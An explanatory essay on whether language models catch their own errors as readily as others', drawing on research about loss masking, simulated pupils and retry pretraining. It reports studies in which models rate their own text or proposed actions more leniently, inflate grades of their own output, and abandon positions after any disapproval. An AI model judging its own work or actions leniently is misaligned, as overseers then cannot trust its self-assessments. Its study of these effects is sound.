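# Critiquing others versus critiquing oneself in language models

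## The question, and the argument that a good critic should be a good self-critic

People use large language models to write text and to check what others have written, for example by marking homework, reviewing code or comparing two answers to a question. In self-critique, a model checks its own text. Researchers study self-critique separately because a model that points out a mistake in someone else's work may leave the same mistake in its own.

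A pupil writes 17 × 6 = 92. A tutor points out that 7 × 6 is 42, so the pupil should have carried a 4, not a 3, and the product is 102. Later, someone asks a language model how many chairs are in 17 rows of 6, and it answers that 17 × 6 = 92, so there are 92 chairs. If the same model makes the tutor's objection when shown the pupil's line, does it follow that it will object to its own line?

The strongest models of 2026 rarely get a product this small wrong, but the example stands in for faults that take longer to find, such as a software bug. The question matters in practice for those faults. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that coding agents review their own proposed code changes, and that assistants with access to tools decide whether their own proposed actions are safe to carry out.

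### Tokens, training and the chat format

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

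$$p_\theta(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n) = p_\theta(w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here *w*₁ is the first token, *w*₂ the second and *w*ₙ the last. The upright bar means "given", and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers the loss, which is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. After training, the software usually generates text by drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A model that gives 102 a probability of 0.9 and 92 a probability of 0.05 will therefore write 92 about one time in twenty.

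Training has two phases. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting this text well takes more than a feel for phrasing. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. To continue a forum thread, it has to simulate the people in the thread, including their goals and writing styles. If the collection includes the pupil's exchange with the tutor, the model learns to predict both the 92 and the objection.

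Developers call the result a base model. It continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then adjust it towards responses that people prefer, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, on tasks where a program can check the result.

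All of this relies on a fixed layout, the chat template, which wraps every message in special markers that give its role. The system role holds background instructions, the user role the person's messages, and the assistant role the model's replies. For the question about the chairs, the model receives one sequence of tokens: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the closing marker. So a conversation is still a document, and the model completes one speaker's part of it. Marks and colleagues compare that speaker, the Assistant, to a character in a story, and they hold that post-training refines the character but the model still works in basically this way.

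Every token contributes to the loss in pretraining, but in instruction tuning developers usually leave out the user's tokens so that the model learns to produce replies rather than questions. This practice is known as loss masking. If the pupil's words were in the user's turn and the tutor's were in the assistant's, only the tutor's words would contribute to the loss.

A model judge is a language model used as an evaluator. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that returns an evaluation of one or more inputs, given some context. In practice, the context is a set of instructions, such as to score a piece of working from 0 to 10 or to choose the better of two answers. The judge can be the same model that wrote the text, as when the user follows the answer about the 92 chairs by asking, "How confident are you that this is right?"

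Judged text is on-policy if the model under test generated it and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or the experimenter. The mistaken 92, for example, is on-policy if the model wrote it and off-policy if an experimenter typed it into the model's answer. Lambert notes that usage is stricter in reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from exactly the current form of the model.

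Both kinds of error have drawbacks as test material. A model that wrote 92 unaided and did not correct it may not have been able to do better. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguishes a model that lacks the knowledge to correct an error from one that has the knowledge but does not activate it. To tell these cases apart, Tsui inserts errors, because an experimenter can put the same wording in the user's turn in one trial and in the assistant's turn in the next. But the model might never have made the inserted errors itself, so a test made up of them may not predict how it treats its real ones.

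### The argument in five premises

The expectation that a good critic will also be a good self-critic comes from a chain of reasoning that looks almost too simple to need stating:

1. Text in which one person corrects another trains the skill of correcting.
2. The same weights write the model's own answers, so the skill is available there.
3. Judging an answer is easier than producing it.
4. The skill switches on when the text is the model's own.
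5. The judgement is then as strict as it is for others' text.

Therefore the model holds its own output to the standard it applies to others.

There are good reasons to accept the first steps of the argument. To predict that the tutor will reply "no, 102", a model needs some internal procedure that gets from 17 × 6 to 102 and detects the mismatch, because knowing polite ways to object isn't enough to produce the number. The formula for next-token prediction also uses the same weights, θ, for every speaker, so there is no separate tutor module that could be unavailable during the assistant's turn.

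There are two reasons for doubt even here. First, in a tutoring dialogue an objection follows a pupil's line fairly often, whatever the line says, so a model could lower its loss by learning when tutors tend to object instead of learning when pupils are wrong. Such a model would look like a good critic until it also objected to a correct line, such as 17 × 6 = 102. Second, a model that can write every character in its training text can write the pupil who notices no mistakes as well as the tutor who catches them, so the Assistant may not be as good at catching mistakes as the tutor.

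The argument needs judging to be easier than producing because the same model does both. If a gap in the model's arithmetic led it to answer 92, the same gap may lead it to approve 92. If checking is easier, a model could fail at the task and still succeed at the check. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example. Filling the grid takes a long time, but anyone can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished one. Wei also acknowledges that some arithmetic takes as much work to check as to do.

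The chairs problem falls somewhere in between. The obvious check on 17 × 6 is to multiply again, which is no easier than the first attempt. An easier check uses the fact that every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so its digits must add up to a multiple of 3. The digits of 92 add up to 11, which rules it out without having to find the correct answer, 102. An easy check can also be weak, since this one would have accepted 96. Researchers measure how much a model gains from checking its answers as the generation–verification gap, which is the improvement in a generator's output from using a verifier's judgements to select among its samples.

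A check can help even when it is no easier than the task. If a model that gives the correct answer, 102, a probability of 0.9 happens to write 92, an independent second attempt will be right nine times in ten, and the disagreement will reveal the error. But once the model has written 92, a second attempt in the same context is not independent, because the model predicts each new token from text that includes 92.

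There is reason to doubt the premise that a model's skill at criticism switches on when the error is its own. After a pupil writes that 17 times 6 is 92, a tutor's objection is a likely next line. After an assistant confidently states the same result, a likely next line uses it, for example to calculate that 92 chairs at 20 euros each cost 1,840 euros. The same weights produce both continuations, and the model may be able to multiply 17 by 6 correctly in both cases. There may just be nothing in the second text that makes an objection probable. The premise could still hold, because people do sometimes write "wait, that can't be right" in the middle of their own working, and developers can train models on text that contains such turns. But it needs separate evidence, because skill at correcting pupils is not evidence that a model will object to its own errors.

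The right fix also depends on the cause. A model that cannot multiply needs to learn how, but when a model fails to activate knowledge it already has, Tsui argues for better post-training or an intervention while the model is writing.

Even if the model does go back to its answer, it may judge it too leniently. Asked for a score from 0 to 10, a model might give the pupil's answer of 92 a score of 2, because the answer is wrong, and give its own answer of 92 a score of 6, because the method was sound and the only mistake was in the carrying. Either score is defensible, but giving one to the pupil and the other to itself is a double standard, which the fifth premise rules out. Khullar and colleagues call this kind of shift self-attribution bias, in which a model rates the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They distinguish it from self-preference,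 a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others', because in that case the judge compares different texts and its own may be better.

### Four senses of "own"

So far "the model's own text" has passed as a plain description. It covers at least four different things.

The most literal sense in which a text is a model's own is that the same weights produced it. Even this is ambiguous. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list candidates for what a model's "I" refers to, among them its weights, the process running at the moment and the whole family of related models, and they see no natural boundary that would decide between them. If last year's version of the model wrote 92 and this year's version reads it, the slip is the model's own if identity is based on the model family, but not if it is based on weights.

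Text can also be the model's own by position, meaning that it appears in the assistant's turn, whether or not the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API*, a developer's program by default resends the full conversation with every request, and the earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". A developer can write 17 × 6 = 92 into one of them, and the template will mark it the same way as a real reply. Claude 4.5 and earlier models also accept a prefill, an unfinished answer that the developer writes and the model continues. Newer Claude models reject prefills, so an experimenter who wants to plant a mistake in the middle of an answer has to use an older Claude model or a model from another provider.

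In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) show a model a wrong product, 5 × 16 = 96, using exactly the same text each time but presenting it as the model's own thought, a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory.

A third sense is resemblance. Text is familiar to a model when the model assigns its tokens high probabilities, which is called low perplexity. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity, but other writing can too, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposes that familiarity is the root of self-preference, regardless of who wrote the text. Style and content can also come from different sources within one text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), a judge paraphrases a competitor's answer, which puts the competitor's reasoning in the judge's wording.

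Finally, researchers can label the text as the model's own or another's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) label the material a judge will score as "your own selection" or "another language model". They apply each label to material from both sources, so half of the labels are false.

The pupil's slip shows that these four senses can combine freely. A sum alone has too few words to show a style, so the example needs a sentence or two of working around it.

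| Where the text with 17 × 6 = 92 comes from | Same weights | Assistant's turn | Model's style | Labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it in answer to the question about chairs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A user pastes that answer into a new conversation and asks for a check | yes | no | yes | no |
| An experimenter copies the pupil's working into the assistant's turn | no | yes | no | no |
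| A second model, trained to imitate the first, writes it, and a user asks the first model to check it | no | no | yes | no |
| A user sends the pupil's working and adds "you wrote this earlier" | no | no | no | yes |

In ordinary use, origin, position and style occur together, as in the top row, so watching a model overlook its own error in a normal conversation cannot show which of them mattered. Experimenters have to vary them separately, and what they can conclude depends on which one they vary. The premise that the skill is available requires only that the weights be the same. The premises about switching on and about strictness could hold for text that carries a label but fail for text in the assistant's turn, or the reverse. Tsui's paired trials differ only in the role that the template gives to the error, so Tsui limits the claims to conversational role and makes none about authorship.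 Khullar and colleagues vary origin and presentation independently. Within presentation, they distinguish an explicit statement of who wrote the text from the implicit cue of finding it in an earlier assistant turn.

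## What a model learns from reading both sides of a tutoring dialogue

The argument's first premise is that a model learns to correct mistakes from text in which one person corrects another. In pretraining, the model also learns to make those mistakes, because it has to predict the pupil's lines as well as the tutor's.

### One loss, two speakers

Take the pupil's exchange with the tutor as a dialogue of four turns: the tutor asks for 17 × 6, the pupil answers 92, the tutor points out the slip in carrying, and the pupil changes the answer to 102. Each token belongs to one speaker, so the pretraining loss splits into two sums:

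$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{tutor}} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{learner}} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

$w_{<t}$ stands for everything both speakers wrote before token $w_t$. The model reads both speakers in both sums, and the sums differ only in which tokens the model has to predict. Training on either sum adjusts the same weights, θ.

The tutor's objection can teach a model more about correcting than the rest of the tutor's words, because predicting the numbers in it takes more than knowing that tutors often object. The opening question teaches much less, since almost any multiplication problem could appear there.

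Training on the pupil's first answer, by contrast, pushes the model towards making the same mistakes as pupils, and as often. Suppose that 70 of every 100 pupils in the training text answer 102 and 30 answer 92. A model that gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on the answer, using natural logarithms. A model that gives 102 a probability of 0.99 and 92 a probability of 0.01 is better at arithmetic, but its average loss is 1.39. A slip in carrying leads to 92 and not to 57, so 92 is the more likely mistake, and a model that can multiply is better placed to work that out.

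The pupil revises the answer in the last turn, right after the tutor objects. This is the only place in the dialogue where a speaker corrects their own words. A model can learn from it that pupils change their answers when a tutor objects, but not to recheck an answer that nobody has questioned, because nobody in the dialogue does that. Speakers elsewhere in pretraining text do catch their own slips. The first premise is plausible on this account, but in every example one speaker makes the mistake and another objects to it.

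### What loss masking removes

Post-training changes the balance between the two sums. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the loss with a separate weight for each side of the conversation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{prompt}} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda_r \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right]$$

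The prompt is the user's side, the response is the assistant's, and *N* is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Ordinary loss masking sets λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1. Setting both to 1 treats the conversation like any other pretraining document.

When the pupil speaks in the user's turns and the tutor in the assistant's, ordinary masking removes the whole learner sum from the loss. The model gets no further practice in writing 92, but it also gets none in writing the revised 102, the dialogue's only example of a speaker correcting their own work. The tutor's objection still counts in full, and because the 92 stays in the context, the model still learns to respond to it. Masked training on tutoring dialogues therefore gives the model practice in correcting others but not in revising its own answers.

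Masked pupil tokens have zero weight in the loss, so they train the model neither to write like the pupil nor to avoid doing so. What the model learned about pupils in pretraining may therefore survive, or it may drift as training on the tutor's tokens changes the parameters used for both speakers.

Several experiments have put the prompt tokens back into the loss. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave them full weight and found that this helped mainly when the training data paired long prompts with short responses, or when there were few training examples. In one such case, a Llama 2 model's win rate against an older model on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. With LIMA, a training set of only 1,030 examples, the win rate hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, since the models fitted their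 training examples less closely and predicted new ones better.

Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 combinations of weights on five base models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. Ordinary masking never gave the best average score over five benchmarks, and full weight on both sides gave it for only one of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best weights beat ordinary masking by an average of about 6.55% in relative terms. That figure probably overstates the gain a developer would see, because it takes the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks that measure the gain, and a developer would have to choose the weights in advance.

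These results show that a model can learn something useful from the masked half of a conversation. They provide little evidence about learning from pupils, since the prompts in such datasets are mostly instructions and questions, with few mistaken solutions. The benchmarks also did not test whether a model trained on both halves became better or worse at finding its own errors.

### Rewriting mathematics as conversation

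In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what a model gains from training on dialogues. They had Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained assistant, rewrite passages of mathematical web pages as seven kinds of conversation. They then continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter base model, already trained on 700 billion tokens, for another 50 billion. Two thirds of the additional tokens were mathematics, and only the form of the mathematics changed between runs. The main test was GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems.

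| Form of the mathematical text | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased web pages | 11.68 |
| Original web pages | 12.96 |
| Two professors | 13.50 |
| Layman and expert | 17.74 |
| Interview | 20.92 |
| Two students | 21.30 |
| Teacher and student | 22.74 |
| Debate | 23.96 |
| Joint problem solving | 24.72 |

The scores are low because the model was small and had no post-training, but the differences are large. Paraphrasing the pages did not help, so having a strong model reword them does not by itself explain the gain. Akter and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference in knowledge between the speakers. A teacher has to spell things out for a student, and two students have to work things out together. Two professors each assume the other already knows the subject, so their discussion stays shallow. Consistent with this, the professors' dialogues shared more wording with the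 original pages than any other kind of dialogue did.

The explanation fits the result for the professors better than it fits the order of the other kinds of dialogue. The layman and the expert have the widest gap in knowledge, yet their dialogues gave the smallest gain of the six kinds that clearly helped. Akter and colleagues reply that a wide gap helps more with general knowledge, and the layman's dialogues produced the best score of any single kind on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. For mathematics, they argue, it matters more that the speakers close a shared gap together. But the teacher and student dialogues led to slightly better scores on GSM8K than the dialogues between two students, which we would not expect from that account.

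Another possibility is that the gain came from the 70B model's own skill, through the steps it added. Akter and colleagues repeated the joint problem-solving run with dialogues written by a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and accuracy fell only from 24.72% to 22.37%, so the size of the model writing the dialogues explains little. But the smaller model was also a trained assistant, so some of the gain could still have come from its own knowledge.

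The experiment did not test the first premise directly, because every benchmark scored answers to questions. None tested whether the model could find a mistake in someone else's text, and Akter and colleagues did not measure self-correction. The sample dialogues they publish also contain very little correcting for a model to learn from. Their instructions for the dialogues describe a student who has questions and a teacher who solves them step by step, with no mention of mistakes. In the sample, the student reads a graph of a chemical reaction and makes no mistakes, correctly identifying the reactant, the product and the region of equilibrium, and the teacher confirms each answer.

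The sample with two students contains an error that neither of them notices. They discuss five polling companies, each with a 3-point margin of error, and make up some results. Company B has 38% and company C has 50%, so their ranges don't overlap, and the students conclude that B is unreliable. But this only implies that at least one of the two is wrong, as one of the students had said earlier. On the students' numbers, C is more suspicious than B, because its range doesn't overlap with those of three other companies, compared with two for B. A model that trains on this dialogue learns to write a faulty inference followed by a second speaker's agreement.

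In a third sample, the mistake is in the original web page, which sets the task of converting 1.4 "into decimal" but then converts it into a percentage. In the dialogue, the expert says the task is to convert 1.4 into a percent. The rewriting model has fixed the mistake, but no speaker points it out, so the dialogue contains no correction for the next model to learn from.

Automatic filtering would not have caught the polling error. Akter and colleagues first had the 70B model grade its own dialogues, but it rated about 96% of them as high quality, and on 20 examples its overall scores barely correlated with those of human raters. They instead discarded dialogues of fewer than 50 tokens. *MIND* is good evidence that explanations written as dialogue make a model better at solving problems, which a tutor needs to be able to do. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether dialogues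 full of real mistakes and objections would also make it a better critic.

### The learner's voice after post-training

If pretraining teaches a model to write the learner's side of a dialogue and masking does not remove that ability, a finished assistant should still be able to play a learner. Researchers who need simulated users and pupils have tried using assistants this way and found that they do it poorly.

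In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained base models on about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models learned to predict the person's turns, with the assistant's turns as context, whereas ordinary masking trains a model to predict only the assistant's turns. The researchers call these user language models, and compared them with assistants prompted to act as users.

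Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulated user stays in role. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would not supply it. The 8-billion-weight model trained to simulate users stayed in role 94% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o-mini and 39% for the larger GPT-4o. When GPT-4o broke role, it usually answered the question. Llama 3 8B Instruct also did worse than a Llama assistant with 1 billion weights. From comparisons like these, the researchers conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users. However, they compared only two pairs of models, and the larger model in each pair scored better on one or two of the six measures.

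Another of their measurements suggests that post-training does not wipe out the user's voice. They tested how probable each model finds the words of real users, regardless of what it would write itself, and the Llama assistants did better than the base models they came from. This is probably in part because the base models had less experience of the chat format. An assistant can predict users' words fairly well and still drift back into answering questions when it has to write as a user. Naous and colleagues got better user models by training a base model than by training an assistant, and they describe base models as neutral starting points that developers can train towards either role.

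Users are not necessarily learners, and they may make few mistakes. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, had GPT-4.1 play a novice in chemistry and compared its output with 630 remarks that ten real students made while solving problems aloud. The students spoke in fragments. When one said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a formula and a worked solution to the whole problem. It also overestimated how well the students would do. Given only the previous remark, it put their average chance of getting the next step right at 69%, when they succeeded about 36% of the time. Giving it more context raised the estimate to 83%.

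Borchers and colleagues suggest that training text is part of the cause, because it consists largely of polished expert solutions. If so, the learner's turns may contribute little to the pretraining loss. Some tutoring dialogues include real mistakes, but textbooks and model answers leave them out.

Programming tasks show more clearly how long a simulated novice stays wrong. In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) had models play students writing short physics simulations in Python, and measured how often a run repeated a type of error. When simply told to act as a student, Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated an error in 7.8% of runs and solved the task every time, in about six steps. In the paper's own system, the same model repeated an error in 86.2% of runs and solved the task in 10%.

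The system needed several mechanisms to achieve this. A controller that Wang and colleagues fitted to logs of real students decides when the simulated student plans, writes code or debugs. A separate component blocks chosen concepts, so that the student behaves as if they did not exist, and the system hides error messages while the student is in an impulsive phase. One call to the model makes the plan, and another is instructed to write code that follows the plan as given. When Wang and colleagues merged the two calls, repeated errors fell to 65.3%, because the model silently fixed mistakes it was supposed to make.

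Wang and colleagues compare the 86.2% with the plain model's 7.8% and an older rule-based simulator's 92.0%, but not with a rate for real students, so it should not be taken as the true rate among novices. The 7.8% also isn't a pure measure of how well the plain model notices its own mistakes, because the program's error messages showed that something had gone wrong, and often where.

### How the extra knowledge leaks out

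*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, November 2026) examines moments when a simulated pupil knows too much. Teachers in training had practised on simulated children, each with a written profile of what the child knows and gets wrong. One child, Raphael, does not understand borrowing. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. When asked how many apples are left after someone takes 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295.

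Xu and colleagues call this competence leakage and divide it into two kinds. In knowledge leakage, as with the apples, the pupil uses knowledge that the profile rules out. In metacognition leakage, the pupil recognises a misconception that it is supposed to hold. One simulated Raphael, offered a hint, replied that he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. Knowledge leakage made up 37% to 67% of the departures from the profile, depending on the lesson, and metacognition leakage 8% to 12%. Xu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, because they did not control how often the teachers' questions gave the pupil an opportunity for each kind.

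They then replayed the lead-up to known leaks. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again in 62% of cases when given only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when a conversation came before it. These figures do not measure how often simulated pupils leak in general, because every transcript in the study had at least one departure and the replayed questions had caused a leak before.

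More capable models mostly leaked less, which seems at odds with the finding that better assistants make worse simulated users. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a detailed profile gives a model that is good at following instructions specific details to work from. Extra reasoning did not bring the same benefit, and in the replays with a conversation, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more when set to reason at length than when it did not reason.

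Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its knowledge still affects what the simulated pupil does, and by default the pupil tends to correct itself.

### Why leaked corrections do not rule out missed errors

These findings may support the argument in five premises less than they appear to. Models correct themselves even when instructed to stay wrong, so it seems odd that they would let their own errors stand. But these corrections happen under conditions that an assistant's real mistakes often do not meet.

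An experiment by Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, helps to show which conditions matter. They gave models a mathematics problem and a wrong answer that a pupil with a particular misconception would give, and asked them to play that pupil. A teacher then responded in one of three ways. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong. A believable pupil would change to the correct answer mostly after targeted feedback. To measure this, Do and colleagues define a selective flip score:

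$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

The three *F*s are the rates at which the simulated pupil changes to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near 1 means the pupil responds to what the teacher says, and a score near 0 means all feedback has the same effect.

On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B changed to the correct answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback, so its score was about 0.02. The other six models scored between 0 and 0.14 across all conditions. Telling a model to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Some models could write a convincing account of the pupil's faulty reasoning but abandoned it as soon as the teacher objected. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of disapproval as a cue to solve the problem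 from scratch.

To see what this implies for real errors, it helps to split a successful correction into two parts:

$$P(\text{corrects}) = P(\text{tries again}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries again})$$

After generic feedback, GPT-OSS-120B corrected 93% of the wrong answers, so both factors must have been at least 0.93. The first was high because of the teacher's remark, and the second because the problems were easy for the model. The researchers chose the wrong answers themselves, so the errors didn't reflect a weakness in the model's arithmetic.

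An assistant that has just told someone there are 92 chairs may not get such a remark. If it has the knowledge but does not activate it, Tsui's first factor is close to zero and the second is close to one.

The second factor also tends to be lower for real errors, because a model makes most of its mistakes on problems that are hard for it. If a model gets 99% of 500 easy questions and 50% of 500 hard ones right, it makes 5 mistakes on the easy questions and 250 on the hard ones. About 98% of its real errors are on questions where a fresh attempt would succeed only half the time. If a researcher instead assigns wrong answers to the easy questions, a fresh attempt would succeed 99% of the time.

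A leak can happen without the model noticing a mistake. When the simulated Raphael said 295 apples, the model had solved a new problem correctly without going back to find the error in the earlier answer of 351. Metacognition leakage is closer to real self-correction, but in Xu and colleagues' example, the teacher had just given a hint, and the profile in the model's instructions explicitly described the misconception. A model reading its own answer about the chairs has no such description of the error.

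### A hypothesis about the tutor

Something about the assistant's own voice may also make it slow to try again. This hypothesis combines the two sums in the pretraining loss with the persona selection model, the view of Marks and colleagues that the Assistant is a character which post-training refines. As a consequence, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, post-training assembles the assistant from personas that the model has already learned, and the traits of those personas constrain the assistant.

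In a tutoring dialogue, the tutor resembles a helpful assistant far more than the pupil does. The tutor knows the subject, answers questions and corrects mistakes politely. If post-training draws on this character, the assistant should inherit its readiness to correct other people. But tutors in training text seldom get the arithmetic wrong, so they seldom have to take anything back, and the assistant may also inherit a low probability of retracting what it has said. The tutor's confidence was justified because the person who wrote the tutor's lines knew the arithmetic. The assistant can copy that confidence, but its answers are only as accurate as the model's own arithmetic.

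Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis. The teacher in the sample from *MIND* makes no mistakes, and GPT-4o went back to answering questions even when its task was to ask them. But the hypothesis relies on a small part of the training text. Pretraining text also includes mathematicians finding gaps in their own proofs and forum users editing their posts, and the assistant could draw on these examples too. Developers of reasoning models also train them directly on long working-out with false starts and corrections.

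A simpler explanation, without personas, is that the most likely line after any confidently stated result may be one that uses it. To distinguish the two explanations, one could have a model write with equal confidence as a tutor and as someone who often makes mistakes and takes them back. The model should retract its own real errors less often as the tutor if the tutor's character is the cause, and equally often in both voices if the simpler explanation is right. The method behind *MIND* could supply training text for a stronger test by rewriting the same mathematics twice, once with a tutor who never errs and once with a tutor who sometimes errs and says so.

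None of the studies of simulated users and pupils makes this comparison. In the closest experiment, Minder and colleagues show that a persona planted in pretraining can shape the later assistant. They inserted short first-person comments by a character with a fixed set of values into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection, then trained models on the documents and comments together. Adding the comments from the start of pretraining, rather than only near the end, made the finished assistant follow those values more closely. In the larger of two model sizes, it also reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by a further 19 percentage points. The benefit shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character.

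That result makes it more believable that an assistant could take on a tutor's habits. However, Minder and colleagues measured values, resistance to misuse and general ability, but not how the assistant treats its own mistakes. Every comment in their pretraining text also responds to a document somebody else wrote, so during pretraining the assistant practises judging only other people's text.

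## Whether pretraining alone teaches a model to catch its own errors

The argument's second premise is that a model can apply its skill at correcting others to its own answers, because the same weights produce the corrections and the answers. In a tutoring dialogue, the objection comes at the start of a new speaker's turn. Someone working alone might instead write "17 × 6 = 92, no, I should have carried a 4, so 102". To predict that line, the model has to assign probability to an objection in the middle of a turn, right after the same speaker has stated a result.

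Pretraining text rarely shows a mistake followed by its correction. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that writers usually delete the mistakes they notice. They tested what a model would learn from pretraining text that included both the mistakes and the corrections.

### Pretraining on errors and retries

Ye and colleagues wrote a program that generates school-style word problems with step-by-step solutions. A problem might ask how many backpacks a school has, where that number depends on several other quantities. The arithmetic wraps around at 23 to keep the numbers small, so 17 + 13 is 7. The hard part is calculating the quantities in an order that works, and models mostly go wrong by starting on a quantity before they have all the values it depends on. The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the hardest test problems in the same family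 needed 23.

A model pretrained only on correct solutions solved 77.7% of those hardest problems. Its activations also contained information about its mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. Across all quantities, the probe was right 99% of the time. During generation, whenever the probe signalled an error, the software went back to the end of the previous sentence and had the model generate a new step, with at most ten retries per solution. This raised accuracy only to about 80%.

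The 99% overstates how useful the probe was, because most of the quantities it judged did not involve a mistake by the model. When the model had made a mistake, the probe recognised it only about 60% of the time. The same redrawing method improved accuracy much more with a perfect detector, so missed errors probably explain much of the shortfall. Redrawing also depends on chance, because the model draws the new step from the same probabilities that produced the wrong one.

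Ye and colleagues then pretrained new models on "retry data". Before any correct step, the program could insert a wrong quantity and a marker meaning "go back". The new models had as many training tokens as the one trained on error-free data, but fewer problems, because the retries made solutions longer.

| Training | Accuracy on 23-operation problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining | 77.7 |
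| Error-free pretraining, with the probe triggering retries | about 80 |
| Retry data, 5% chance of an inserted error at each step | 83.9 |
| Retry data, 20% chance | 91.6 |
| Retry data, 50% chance | 93.6 |
| Retry data, 50% chance, inserted errors masked | 94.8 |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA fine-tuning on retry data (20%) | 63.3 to 79.3 |
| Error-free pretraining, then full training on as much retry data (20%) | 88.3 |

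The model made few errors, although it was trained on many. With a 20% chance of an inserted error, it went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At each step, most of the continuations it had seen in training were correct, and the wrong ones were spread over many quantities. Real pupils' mistakes are less random, so a model is more likely to copy them.

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed, did not teach error correction. Training all the weights did, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put errors and corrections into the pretraining text. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in models that predict the amino acids of protein fragments.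 Pretraining with errors and a correction marker improved precision for all nine species tested, while fine-tuning barely helped and the fine-tuned model never used the marker.

Pretraining can therefore teach a model to correct itself if the text contains examples. Ye and colleagues gave their models unusually good examples, in which the inserted errors were the kind the models made and the correction was always right. Ordinary pretraining text contains far fewer examples like these.

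### Errors planted by others and a model's own

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues at the company Essential AI (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 or 32 billion weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The earliest checkpoint had trained on 38 billion tokens of ordinary text and the latest on about 6 trillion, and none had gone through post-training.

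The researchers distinguish between situational reflection (a model examining reasoning from another source) and self-reflection (a model examining its own reasoning). They tested both on six sets of tasks: primary-school mathematics (GSM8K and a cleaned-up version, GSM8K-Platinum), two kinds of code puzzle (CruxEval), general reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and trivia (TriviaQA). In each test, they gave the checkpoint a question and wrong reasoning, followed by "Wait,", and let it continue.

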